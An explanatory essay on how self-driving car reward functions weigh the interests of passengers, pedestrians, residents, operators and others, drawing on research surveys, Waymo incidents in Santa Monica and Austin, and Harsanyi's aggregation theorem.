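# Whose interests a self-driving car's reward function should encode, and how they change with context and region

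## What does a driving reward do, and where do people's interests enter it?

A self-driving car's reward function assigns a number to each step of a drive. It might give a small positive number for each metre towards the destination and a large negative one for a collision. Engineers use reward functions mainly in reinforcement learning and planning. In reinforcement learning, they run the driving software repeatedly, mostly in simulation, and adjust it to collect more reward. In planning, the software on the road generates several possible courses for the next few seconds and chooses the one with the best score. In both cases the car tends to do what scores well, so the reward function determines how much a passenger's lost minute counts against a cyclist's comfort or a slight risk of injury to someone on the pavement.

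A car's driving affects many people who never ride in it. Passengers, other drivers, pedestrians, residents, the manufacturer and the state want different things from it, and what they want may vary with the road, the purpose of the trip and the country. Someone has to decide, openly or by default, which of these interests to include in the reward function and how much weight each gets.

### How a drive gets its score

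A policy (π) is the rule by which the car chooses an action in each situation. A trajectory (τ) is the full course of one drive, meaning the situations the car met and the actions it took, in order. The reward function R has three inputs: the situation s, the action a that the car takes in it, and the situation s′ that follows. Adding up the rewards of a whole drive gives its utility:

G(τ) = Σ R(s, a, s′)

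Here Σ stands for the sum over all steps of the drive, and G is the utility function. Traffic varies, so one policy produces many different drives, and the score of the policy is an average:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

E stands for the expected value, which is the average utility over all the drives the policy could produce, weighted by how likely each drive is. One policy is better than another if its J is higher. Knox, Allievi and colleagues use these definitions in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023, first circulated in 2021), and warn that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises. Engineers who build planners usually use a cost function, which is the same measure with the sign reversed.

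The reward R depends on a set of attributes, each a measured outcome such as delay, collision or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt). Each attribute has a weight that sets how much it counts against the others. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, found that researchers commonly multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results, and that the most common terms were collision for safety and speed for efficiency.

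LeTS-Drive, a research system for driving through crowds, has a simple reward function. As Knox and colleagues reproduce it, the car loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second the trip takes, another 0.1 for every tenth of a second in which it speeds up or slows down, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) if it hits a pedestrian or a fixed obstacle, where v is its speed in metres per second. In an invented example, the car comes to a corner where a woman is waiting to cross. If it stops for her, the trip takes 35 seconds, 10 of them spent braking and pulling away, so it loses 35 points for time and 10 for speed changes, and G = −45. If it carries on in front of her, the trip takes 30 seconds with 6 seconds of speed changes, so G = −36, which is 9 points better than stopping.

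Carrying on also risks hitting her, and J, as an average, includes that risk. A collision at 5 metres per second subtracts 25,500 points, compared with the 9 points gained by carrying on. A policy of carrying on therefore has the higher J as long as the chance of a collision at each such crossing stays below about 1 in 2,800. The weights make this an acceptable risk to put on a pedestrian for a slightly quicker and smoother trip, even if nobody ever decided that it was.

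The sum leaves out the woman's own wait, so G is the same whether she stands at the kerb for five seconds or five minutes. Knox and colleagues, following earlier work by Dario Amodei and others, treat such an omission as implicitly expressing indifference to the outcome. Suppose the designers add an attribute that costs 20 points whenever the car makes a pedestrian give way. Carrying on then scores −56, and stopping scores higher. Suppose instead that they leave her out and double the weight on smoothness, for the passenger's sake. Stopping then scores −55 and carrying on scores −42, so the car has even less reason to stop. When the score includes only one party's comfort, giving that comfort more weight can make the car treat everyone else worse.

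Driving rewards often omit something they need. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten published rewards and judged that every one lacked at least one necessary attribute. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies by self-play, in which many copies of a policy drive among each other in simulation. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they traced part of their policies' shortfall against an earlier system to "a missing incentive to stop at stop signs". A reward can sometimes produce an outcome it omits. For example, a car rewarded for avoiding collisions will often give way, but only as far as doing so helps it avoid them.

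Giving a term a weight of zero has the same effect as omitting it from the reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes experiments with two networks that differed only in their rewards. The simple reward had a weight of 0 for comfort and 0.5 for collisions, and the complex reward raised these to 0.05 and 3.0.

### Stakeholders and context

Knox and colleagues list many plausible attributes of driving: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience, and effects on the world outside the car, from cyclists and people in other cars to the climate. They separately argue that the utility function should conform to the interests of its stakeholders, who are numerous and change with the context. Most of the later questions about region and context depend on this second claim.

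A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the car's driving affects. Stakeholders include passengers and other end consumers, partner businesses such as taxi and ride-sharing companies, car manufacturers, government regulators, funders of research, people nearby (pedestrians, cyclists, residents, passengers in other vehicles) and society at large. Two cars from different manufacturers may have different stakeholders, or the same ones with different weights. The same may be true of one car in two contexts, where a context is any circumstance of the drive that changes who is affected or how much each interest should count. The driving region is one example, because values, preferences and driving culture (the informal habits that drivers in one place share and expect of each other) may differ substantially between regions.

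Knox and colleagues name two remedies. Designers could write a separate reward function for each context (R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on), or they could make the context part of what the system observes, so that a single reward function R(s, a, s′, c) takes the context c as an input. Knox and colleagues see an advantage in the single function, since a policy could then learn across many contexts and generalise to new ones.

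This argument is cautiously worded and rests on plausibility, with no cited measurement of how far interests differ between regions and no test of either remedy. Different driving also does not require a different reward. A car with one fixed reward will already behave differently in a city where drivers leave small gaps than in one where they leave large ones, because it meets different situations in which different actions score well. A new reward becomes necessary only if the stakeholders change or the same outcome deserves a different weight. Whether regions differ in either of these ways is partly an empirical question and partly an ethical one.

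Much of the difficulty comes from treating three questions as one: what to measure, whose interests count, and how much each counts. Choosing collision as an attribute answers only the first, since a collision can hurt a passenger, a pedestrian or the owner of a wall. The LeTS-Drive reward applies the same penalty for hitting a person as for hitting a fixed obstacle at the same speed, so it includes the pedestrian's interest but gives it no separate weight.

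A little notation helps to keep the questions apart. Let vᵢₖ be how strongly stakeholder i cares about attribute k, and let λᵢ be how much the interests of stakeholder i count. If interests simply add up, the weight on attribute k is

wₖ = Σ λᵢ vᵢₖ

with the sum running over everyone whose interests count. Deciding what to measure fixes the attributes k. Deciding whose interests count fixes who is in the sum, and deciding how much they count fixes the λ's. A published reward shows only the finished wₖ. If only passengers mind hard braking, a weight of 6 on it could mean that they mind it at 6 and count at 1, or that they mind it at 3 and count double. Nobody can recover the difference from the reward alone, and it matters, because the two sorts of number call for different evidence. A good survey could estimate how much cyclists mind a close pass. No survey of cyclists could establish how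 much cyclists ought to count.

Combining a reward's attributes by adding them is an assumption. Knox and colleagues doubt that a weighted sum is always right, since success might require several conditions to hold at once, such as arriving and not having crashed. They also suggest money as a possible common scale, because the attributes come in different units.

### Where current systems use rewards

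Recent driving systems mostly use rewards after a first stage of imitation, in which a network learns from recordings to reproduce what human drivers did. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers do next and explains why imitation is not enough. Small errors accumulate once the car's own actions determine the situations it meets. Imitation training also measures distance from the expert's path, so it can give the same score to a smooth trajectory and one full of hard braking, whereas a reward can score them differently. *RAD* (2025) combined reinforcement learning with imitation after the first stage and reports a collision rate three times lower than that of imitation-based methods, although the comparison used digital reconstructions of roads rather than real traffic.

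NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives an unusually explicit reward formula. The model writes out its reasoning as well as a path, and two of the three parts of its reward concern the reasoning. The third penalizes three things about the path, each with its own weight: squared distance from the path the expert drove, collision, and jerk. The jerk penalty is for the passengers, and the collision penalty protects both them and anyone the car might hit. No term penalizes a near miss or a delay to the traffic behind, so these count only as far as the expert's driving already took account of them.

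Researchers can also train one policy under many weightings. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) used a reward that was a weighted sum of terms for safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort. The researchers drew its twelve coefficients at random for each simulated car and gave them to the policy as an input, so that a single policy learned a range of driving styles. To use the policy, they fixed the coefficients at one "careful-driver" setting. By choosing those twelve numbers, the researchers decided what counts as careful driving and whom the car should be careful towards.

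Designers sometimes choose reward terms for reasons that have little to do with people. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that a standard learning algorithm failed on a popular many-term reward when they enlarged the batches of training data. They propose a reward based mainly on one term, route completion. This is a sensible solution to a training problem, but it also gives the most weight to the interest of whoever ordered the trip.

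Companies with cars on the road say less about their reward weights. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that learns in simulation from rewards and penalties, while a second model, the Critic, judges its driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company tunes the Critic to catch faults ranging from dangerous or illegal driving to rough turns and uncomfortable braking, and uses feedback from riders and communities to find things to improve. A separate layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a hard backstop, which suggests that no gain in comfort or speed can outweigh it, unlike a term in a weighted sum. Neither post gives the weights, so outsiders can learn some of what Waymo measures but almost nothing about how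 it trades one thing against another.

Scores are also used while the car is driving. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) describes a common two-stage planning method in which one component proposes candidate trajectories and another scores them and selects one. Aurora's *AI Alignment* calls the company's version a "Proposer-Ranker" architecture. The developer Motional has published a similar design, *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which first searches for a set of safe candidates and then uses a learned scoring function to pick the most human-like. Motional says the ranking model in a related planner scores safety, comfort and human-likeness. Hardly anyone on the road wants human-likeness for its own sake, so it presumably stands in for something that other people do want, such as being able to predict the car.

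### Interests in a system that only imitates

Pure imitation needs no reward for safety or comfort, because training measures only how far the system's actions differ from those of the human drivers. People's interests still enter through the recordings. A driver who waits for a pedestrian, or squeezes past a cyclist to save a few seconds, makes a tradeoff between people's interests, and a system that copies the driver accurately repeats that tradeoff. The developer also affects these tradeoffs by choosing which drivers to copy.

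Tesla's *Article 39*, a body of evidence supporting European approval of its supervised driving system, describes a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's driving software, argues in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that this is a strength because the system can pick up subtle value judgments from real driving. He has a point, since human drivers make allowances for other people that no one has managed to write down as a formula. But the recordings show the consideration that drivers chose to give others, which may be less than those others would ask for.

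Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match the surrounding traffic. To support this, it reports on 708 European samples in which the system exceeded the limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car went no faster than the median of the traffic around it. This comparison uses the surrounding drivers as the standard, but a resident beside the road might well prefer that the car keep to the posted limit.

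Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique behind Motional's scoring function, is meant to reveal the hidden trade-offs by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. As Zhu and Zhao explain, several rewards may explain the same driving equally well, so the method needs another principle to choose among them. For example, a recording of a driver slowing down outside a school looks the same whether the driver cares about the children or only fears a fine.

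## Who has a stake in how the car drives, and what does each want?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that the ethics of self-driving cars should pay more attention to ordinary driving, such as how to approach a crossing with poor visibility, when to turn across oncoming traffic, and how fast to go. These situations matter because they are so common and designers have to specify what the car does in them. Writers on the subject often start instead from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will kill someone whatever happens and a person has to choose whom. Himmelreich also objected that trolley cases seem to call for a moral verdict where a political answer is needed.

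A human driver turning across oncoming traffic judges each gap separately, while a company with a thousand self-driving cars chooses one rule for all of them. If each car makes 30 such turns a day, the rule covers 30,000 turns a day. Accepting gaps half a second shorter saves the passengers some waiting and makes some oncoming drivers brake. Hardly anyone gets hurt either way, but each turn trades a little of one person's time or comfort for another's.

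*How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) quotes Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-technology supplier Mobileye, who calls the tradeoff between safety and speed "the one thing that really affects 99% of the moral questions". The percentage is a figure of speech, and the quote doesn't specify whose safety or whose speed he means. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist interviewed for the same article, asks whether the car is serving its passengers, the robotaxi company or other road users. For instance, a fast route lets the company fit in more paid trips but may put everyone nearby at more risk.

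Gilbert (2021) writes in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* that the main purpose of driving is to connect people to other activities, such as work and shopping. If so, some people with a stake in a drive may be nowhere near the car.

### The stakeholders and their attributes

Knox and colleagues' examples of stakeholders leave out insurers, emergency services and animals, all of which can gain or lose from how a car drives. The table below adds them and suggests a measurable attribute for each party's interest.

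| Stakeholder | What it wants | Attributes that could stand for this | Say in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | To arrive soon, unhurt and at ease | Trip time, jerk, injuries in the car | Indirect, through custom and complaints; sometimes a choice of driving profile |
| Fleet operator | Many paid trips per car at low cost | Trips per hour, energy per kilometre, time out of service | Direct if it also writes the software, otherwise by contract |
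| Manufacturer | Sales, a good name, little liability | Collisions it must pay for, wear, complaints | Direct |
| Insurer | Few and predictable claims | Expected cost of claims per kilometre | Indirect, through premiums and conditions |
| Regulator | Lawful driving and acceptable safety | Traffic violations, injuries per kilometre | Sets limits, seldom weights |
| Pedestrians | To cross without injury, fright or a long wait | Injuries, closest distance, seconds at the kerb | Usually none, except through politics and the courts |
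| Cyclists | Room, and no sudden moves | Passing distance, difference in speed | As for pedestrians |
| Other drivers | Predictable behaviour and no needless delay | Following distance, forced braking, delay behind the car | Little |
| Emergency services | A clear road and a clear scene | Seconds of delay to a responding vehicle | Through talks with companies and through regulation |
| Residents | Quiet, dark nights, clean air | Noise and light at the window, exposure to exhaust | Through complaints, city government and the courts |
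| Society at large | Access to places, low emissions, roads that flow | CO₂, delay across the network, travel time to jobs and shops | Through legislation |
| Animals | To avoid injury and disturbance | Collisions by size or species, noise in habitats | None, unless people act for them |

The rows describe roles, and one person may hold several in a day. Passengers become pedestrians when they get out of the car, and may also live beside the road. The attributes are also only rough stand-ins for what people want. For example, sensors can time a pedestrian's wait at the kerb but cannot measure how much a late stop frightened her.

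Operators may want their cars to favour one another, which no other road user wants. According to Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst quoted by Berk, companies could decide to have their cars favour others in the same fleet when a conflict arises, and no regulation covered this in 2024. Shalev-Shwartz argues that who owns a car should make no difference. A reward function could encode this favouritism implicitly. If it penalised delay only to the company's own cars, they would give way to each other more readily than to anyone else.

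Animals have the weakest position. Waymo's David Margines told Berk that for large animals the company prioritises reducing the risk of injury to humans, and that for small ones, such as chipmunks and birds, braking or swerving can itself be dangerous. The bioethicist Peter Singer replied that the aim should be to minimise harm to all animals, human and nonhuman, and worried that programmers would favour humans and their pets. Margines's argument is a good reason not to brake hard for a squirrel with a lorry close behind, but it doesn't justify giving the squirrel a weight of zero, since on an empty road the car could slow down at almost no risk to anyone. Even a very small weight would change what the car does on that empty road, without making it swerve in traffic.

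### Three ways of counting

A party can have a stake in how the car drives because its welfare matters, because it has the authority to set limits, or because it builds the car and pays for it. Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, residents and animals have the first kind of stake, since a drive can go well or badly for them. They are the ones with a claim to be included in the earlier sum, wₖ = Σ λᵢ vᵢₖ.

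A regulator has a different part to play. When it forbids something, it does not ask the designer to weigh its displeasure against a passenger's lost minute. Reinforcement learning already has a form that suits such limits. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe methods that keep a safety-related cost separate from the reward and cap it:

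maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

C(π) is the expected total of that cost under the policy π, and d is the highest total allowed. An authority could choose d without choosing any of the weights in J.

In practice, the manufacturer or whoever else writes the software chooses the weights in the reward function. Paying for the work gives a company this control, but it does not make its interests more important than a cyclist's.

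Much of what regulators and manufacturers want comes from what other people want. A transport ministry wants fewer collisions because people on the road do not want to be hurt. Manufacturers want smooth rides because passengers pay for them, and want to avoid injuries partly because victims can sue. A designer who penalises injuries once for the pedestrian's sake and again because the ministry dislikes them has counted the same interest twice.

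These derived interests only partly reflect the original ones. A company hears about hard braking from its customers, but a pedestrian who waits ten seconds longer at the kerb is not a customer and has nothing to sue over. Similarly, a cyclist who gets a fright and rides on makes no claim, so the insurer has no record of it. Designers who consult only the manufacturer and its insurer will therefore learn mostly about the harms that cost money.

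Companies, regulators and ambulance crews act partly for other people, but they also have interests of their own. Shareholders and employees depend on the company's income, so it affects their welfare and can count for that reason. Regulators need rules that inspectors can check. Ambulance crews want to stay safe at the roadside, as well as to arrive quickly for the patient's sake.

### What published rewards contain

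*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Two of the works reviewed varied the penalty with who or what the car hit. Others added a penalty for near misses or for a short time-to-collision, the number of seconds before two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. Progress usually meant distance covered or speed, and comfort meant gentle acceleration, braking and steering. The traffic rules mostly covered keeping to the lane and the speed limit.

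Progress serves the passengers and the operator. Comfort serves the passengers, although nine of the works left it out. Safety serves everyone the car might hit, but a flat collision penalty does nothing for a cyclist the car narrowly misses. Traffic rules serve the regulator and, through it, the people the rules protect, including residents who benefit from a speed limit. Only one work included right of way in its rules term, although right of way matters a great deal to pedestrians and other drivers.

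None of the four categories covers residents' sleep, delays to ambulances, the climate or animals. Abouelazm and colleagues also criticize the rewards for consistently overlooking fuel, cost and other economic factors, which matter to operators. A stakeholder's lack of power therefore cannot explain every omission. A more likely explanation for many of them is that researchers reward what their simulators output and their benchmarks score.

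Abouelazm and colleagues also criticize the rewards for ignoring context. Researchers typically wrote each reward for one use, such as city driving or merging onto a motorway, and none of the reviewed works adapted its reward to the circumstances of the drive. A reward written for merging hardly needs a pedestrian term, but without one it would serve pedestrians badly in a shopping street.

Later surveys show much the same pattern. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its table of reward terms lists 72 papers with a collision penalty, 21 with a penalty for abrupt or large steering movements, and four with a penalty for jerk. Only three have a term for distance from nearby obstacles. One other paper penalised the car when a pedestrian entered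 its safety buffer. The table has no entry for energy, noise or giving way to emergency vehicles.

Li and colleagues list task completion, safety, efficiency, comfort and traffic compliance as the attributes in use. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses the same four objectives as the 2024 review. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) repeats the criticism that summing all the terms into one number loses the context and the order of priority.

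A recent reward shows what this means for someone outside the car. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds four terms: distance covered along the lane, speed, a penalty for straying from the middle of the lane, and a final bonus or penalty for finishing the route, crashing or leaving the road. Other people enter only through the crash penalty, which is the same for a person as for a wall. The lane penalty is

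R₃ = −β |y| / w

where y is the distance from the middle of the lane, w is the width of the lane and β is the weight. Suppose a car with this reward meets a cyclist in a lane 3.5 metres wide. Moving over by 0.7 metres to give her more room costs it 0.2β at every step, and nothing in the reward repays it unless the move avoids a crash.

Nobody wants a car to stay in the middle of the lane for its own sake. Researchers add reward terms for such behavior because they help the policy learn, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed did this. They advise measuring the outcomes people want and leaving the manner of driving to the policy. They give the example of a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

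Li and colleagues, however, warn that too many terms make a reward hard to tune, send the policy conflicting signals and obscure the main task. A designer who gave each of the twelve stakeholders three terms would have 36 weights to set. Designers can limit the number by using attributes that several parties share, such as delay to anyone outside the car. A researcher testing a learning algorithm in an empty simulated town can also reasonably leave out residents, but the omission becomes a problem if the same reward is later used on a real street.

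### Measuring harm to people away from the road

Gilbert argues that a crude measure of residents' and society's interests is better than leaving them out, which is sometimes excused on the ground that they are too vague to measure. For exhaust fumes, he proposes a small penalty per second for every person near the car, inversely proportional to the square of their distance from the exhaust. Someone 5 metres away counts 16 times as much as someone 20 metres away, and a car trying to reduce the total would avoid crowded streets. Gilbert acknowledges that the formula leaves out the weather, the traffic and the engine type. An electric car has no exhaust, but a similar formula might work for noise, since sound from a small source in the open also weakens with the square of the distance.

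His measure for CO₂ takes account of the extra trips that people make when travel becomes easier. A customer takes a ride r if

u(r) ≥ α t(r) + f(r)

where u(r) is what the ride is worth to the customer, t(r) is how long it takes, α is the value of the customer's time and f(r) is the fare. Emissions are then proportional to the total length of all the rides taken. Imagine a ride worth £12 to someone who values time at 30p a minute, with a fare of £8. If it takes 20 minutes, it costs £14 in all and the customer stays at home. If a faster route cuts it to 10 minutes, it costs £11 and the customer goes. The passenger is better off, and society gets emissions from a trip that would not otherwise have happened.

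Gilbert also proposes measuring how many households would choose good food shops over poor ones, given the cars' travel times. He admits that a system could raise this score by making the poor shops very hard to reach, which many people would find paternalistic. A measure meant to represent someone's interest can therefore work against them, depending on how the system raises it.

Most of these harms depend on which routes the car takes, how many trips it makes and where it parks, and very little on how it steers or brakes. A reward function that scores only the driving will miss them, however well its weights are chosen.

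### Neighbours of a charging lot

Residents of Santa Monica, California, have been in a dispute with Waymo for more than a year over two charging lots that opened beside their homes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo's noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* (2026), 56 cars recharge there around the clock, beeping as they back in and out. In sworn statements described in Fox LA's *Santa Monica calls Waymo charging sites a 'public nuisance'*, one mother said noise from the cars and workers woke her five-year-old son two to four nights a week. Another resident said she no longer heard birds in the morning and blamed the cars, though nobody appears to have tested this.

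Waymo replied that it had updated its software, put up barriers and changed how the cars behave. In its lawsuit, quoted in Fox LA's *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'* (2026), it claims a "material decrease in noise and light levels". In July 2026 a judge found that the city might win and ordered the lots to close from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. while the case continued. A California court overturned that order in September, according to Hall's *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (2026), so overnight charging may resume while the nuisance case goes to trial.

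The July hearing also showed how hard it is to choose an attribute for noise. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo argued the sound could not be a nuisance if it stayed below the legal decibel limit, and that the judge disagreed. A short beep at three in the morning may be lawful and still wake a child, but a reward that penalised only noise above the limit would ignore it. A useful attribute would have to account for the hour, and perhaps for how often the beeps come.

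Residents' interest in quiet also conflicts with other people's interests. Waymo says that closing the lots overnight may deprive riders of safer transport during some of the most dangerous hours on the road. The company's interest here is derived, since it earns the fares, but the riders' need may be real. The reversing beep also warns anyone behind the car, and Waymo says it has worked with federal regulators to make the beep quieter. A driving reward could discourage needless reversing, but it could not move the lots or change their hours, which the company and perhaps the court would have to decide.

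### An ambulance in Austin

On 1 March 2026, at about 2 a.m., a gunman opened fire outside a bar in Austin, Texas. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo car stopped across the road, temporarily blocking emergency vehicles. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes the car inching forward without clearing the way for an ambulance, until a police officer got in and drove it off. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room. The head of the local ambulance service said that his staff arrived within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the obstruction had affected any patient.

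The obstruction was therefore real, but there is no evidence that it injured anyone. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator had found a "pattern" of such interference and demanded a solution from the manufacturers. In Texas, new regulations will require licensing and emergency response plans, according to *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026). Rules like these give ambulance crews some influence over how the cars behave, even though the crews do not write the reward function.

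None of these reports establishes why the car stopped where it did. Its software may have failed to understand the scene or to find a way out, and changing a weight in the reward would not fix that. But a reward made up only of progress, comfort, collisions and the usual traffic rules would be little help in training the car to do better, because it would give blocking an ambulance for 20 seconds much the same score as waiting 20 seconds in an empty street.

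Penalizing the car for delaying other road users would help but would not be enough. If every person's delay counted equally, ten commuters stuck behind the car would outweigh an ambulance with a crew of two. The patient would not count at all, because someone waiting for an ambulance is not a road user.

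## How can different people's interests be put on one scale?

A reward that penalises everyone's delay equally puts people on a common scale, where a minute is a minute whoever loses it. Designers could choose other scales. To compare them, it helps to write the utility of a drive as a sum over people:

G = Σ λᵢ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is a number for how well the drive goes for stakeholder i, and λᵢ is that stakeholder's weight, as before. If each uᵢ is a weighted sum of attributes, this is the earlier sum grouped by stakeholder instead of by attribute.

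The formula assumes that it makes sense to add people's interests and that someone has values for the λ's. Economists have a well-known argument for adding interests, but it doesn't determine the λ's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) shows that a weighted sum of individual utilities reproduces the overall moral ranking of prospects whenever three conditions hold. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The first condition is that each person ranks prospects by their expected utility. The second is that the overall ranking also goes by expected utility. The third, called the Pareto condition, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better overall.

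Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this for two people with very little mathematics. Their proof is easy to apply to a passenger and a pedestrian at a crossing. Suppose each person's own scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome, a minute's wait, to 1 for the best, no wait. If the passenger is indifferent between a 20-second wait and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of no wait and a 20 per cent chance of the full minute, the 20-second wait has a utility of 0.8 for him. Suppose its utility for the pedestrian is 0.6. The overall scale also runs from 0, when both wait a minute, to 1, when neither waits.

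Comparing two coin tosses gives x, the overall value of the passenger and the pedestrian both waiting 20 seconds. In toss A, both wait 20 seconds on heads and a minute on tails. In toss B, the passenger waits 20 seconds and the pedestrian a minute on heads, and the reverse happens on tails. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good by the Pareto condition. If both waiting a minute has value zero, toss A is worth half of x. Toss B is worth half the combined value of its two outcomes, so x equals the sum of those two values.

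In one of these outcomes the pedestrian waits the full minute whatever happens to the passenger, so the overall ranking has to follow the passenger's own. The outcome is therefore worth 0.8 times λ₁, where λ₁ is the overall value of the passenger not waiting at all while the pedestrian waits a minute. By the same reasoning the reverse outcome is worth 0.6 times λ₂, where λ₂ is the overall value of the pedestrian not waiting while the passenger waits a minute. This gives

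x = 0.8 λ₁ + 0.6 λ₂

The rules of probability lead to adding people's interests together, but they don't determine the weights. λ₁ is a moral judgment about how good it is for the passenger to drive through without stopping while the pedestrian waits, and a designer who sets it at 0.3 satisfies the three conditions as well as one who sets it at 0.5.

Harsanyi acknowledged in one note that his postulates allow other considerations to influence the relative weights, and added in another that formally ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorem establishes at most a weighted sum. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem's importance for ethics and also arrive at a weighted sum.

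Adding a premise that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call impartiality would make the weights equal. Under this premise, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Most people would accept this for strangers at a crossing. But applying it requires knowing when two people's losses are equal. For example, a minute waiting at the kerb in the rain is probably worse than a minute waiting in a heated seat.

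Harsanyi also suggested imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A designer could ask which rule for crossings she would want if she were as likely to be the pedestrian as the passenger. This helps check for favouritism, but she still has to guess what waiting is like for someone else.

### Objections to the sum

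The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem describe how people rank gambles and need not measure their well-being. This matters in practice because utility may not fall evenly with each second of delay. A fixed penalty per second scores one pedestrian waiting 60 seconds the same as ten pedestrians waiting 6 seconds each. A penalty on the square of the wait gives 3,600 for the single long wait and 360 in total for the ten short ones. Both rewards are weighted sums, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Greaves thinks the dispute is largely about what the word "well-being" means, but a designer still has to decide how the penalty grows with the wait.

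Greaves also reports that some object to the Pareto condition because people are the authority on their own tastes but not on facts. Suppose passengers and pedestrians all prefer that cars drive faster through a town, but only because they wrongly believe the cars can stop in half the distance. Their agreement is a poor reason for the higher speed. It would be better to ask people which outcomes they prefer and take the probabilities of those outcomes from crash data.

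The best-known objection is about fairness. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that when two people have an equal claim to something only one can have, holding a lottery is better than just giving it to one of them. Imagine two cyclists at opposite ends of a narrow bridge, with time for only one to cross before the car does. G and the average J are the same whether the car always lets the cyclist on the left cross or picks one at random, even though only the random choice gives both cyclists a chance.

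The philosopher John Broome and others reply that the outcomes need a fuller description. If it is bad for a cyclist to lose out without ever having had a chance, that harm should count in her utility. Utilities can then still be added together, but the reward is harder to write. R(s, a, s′) doesn't include how the car made its choice, so designers would have to add that to the situation s.

Another reply is that the lottery is no better than the fixed rule, since one cyclist crosses and the other waits either way. Someone who finds this unconvincing could work out each person's chances first and then penalise inequality between them. The fixed rule gives the cyclists chances of crossing of 1 and 0, while the lottery gives them 0.5 each. But the result is no longer an average of G over possible drives, which is what standard reinforcement learning maximises.

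Diamond's point matters more for a fleet than for a single car. A fleet that always follows the same rule may make the same people wait every day, such as those who live on the minor road at a busy junction. The operator could tally waiting time at each junction and penalise long totals without identifying anyone.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe how people weigh others against themselves with an angle called social value orientation:

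u = cos(φ) · own + sin(φ) · other

At φ = 0° people care only about their own reward, at 45° they care equally about their own and another person's, and at 90° they care only about the other person's. Below zero they want the other person to do badly, and *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) describes drivers in this range as competitive and antagonistic. To find a person's angle, psychologists typically ask them to make a series of choices about how to divide something with someone else. According to *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025), the most common version is the ring measure, and another, the slider, has six main questions and nine optional ones.

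Schwarting and colleagues applied the angle to self-driving cars in 2019. They estimated it for human drivers from the drivers' recorded movements in traffic, and used the estimates to predict what those drivers would do next.

With two people, the formula is a weighted sum in which λ is cos(φ) for oneself and sin(φ) for the other person. Suppose going first saves a passenger 8 seconds and delays a pedestrian by 6. The car's utility from going is 8 cos(φ) − 6 sin(φ), which is positive for angles from 0° to about 53°. A car set to 45° weights both people equally and goes first, because the passenger saves more time than the pedestrian loses, while a car set to 60° gives way.

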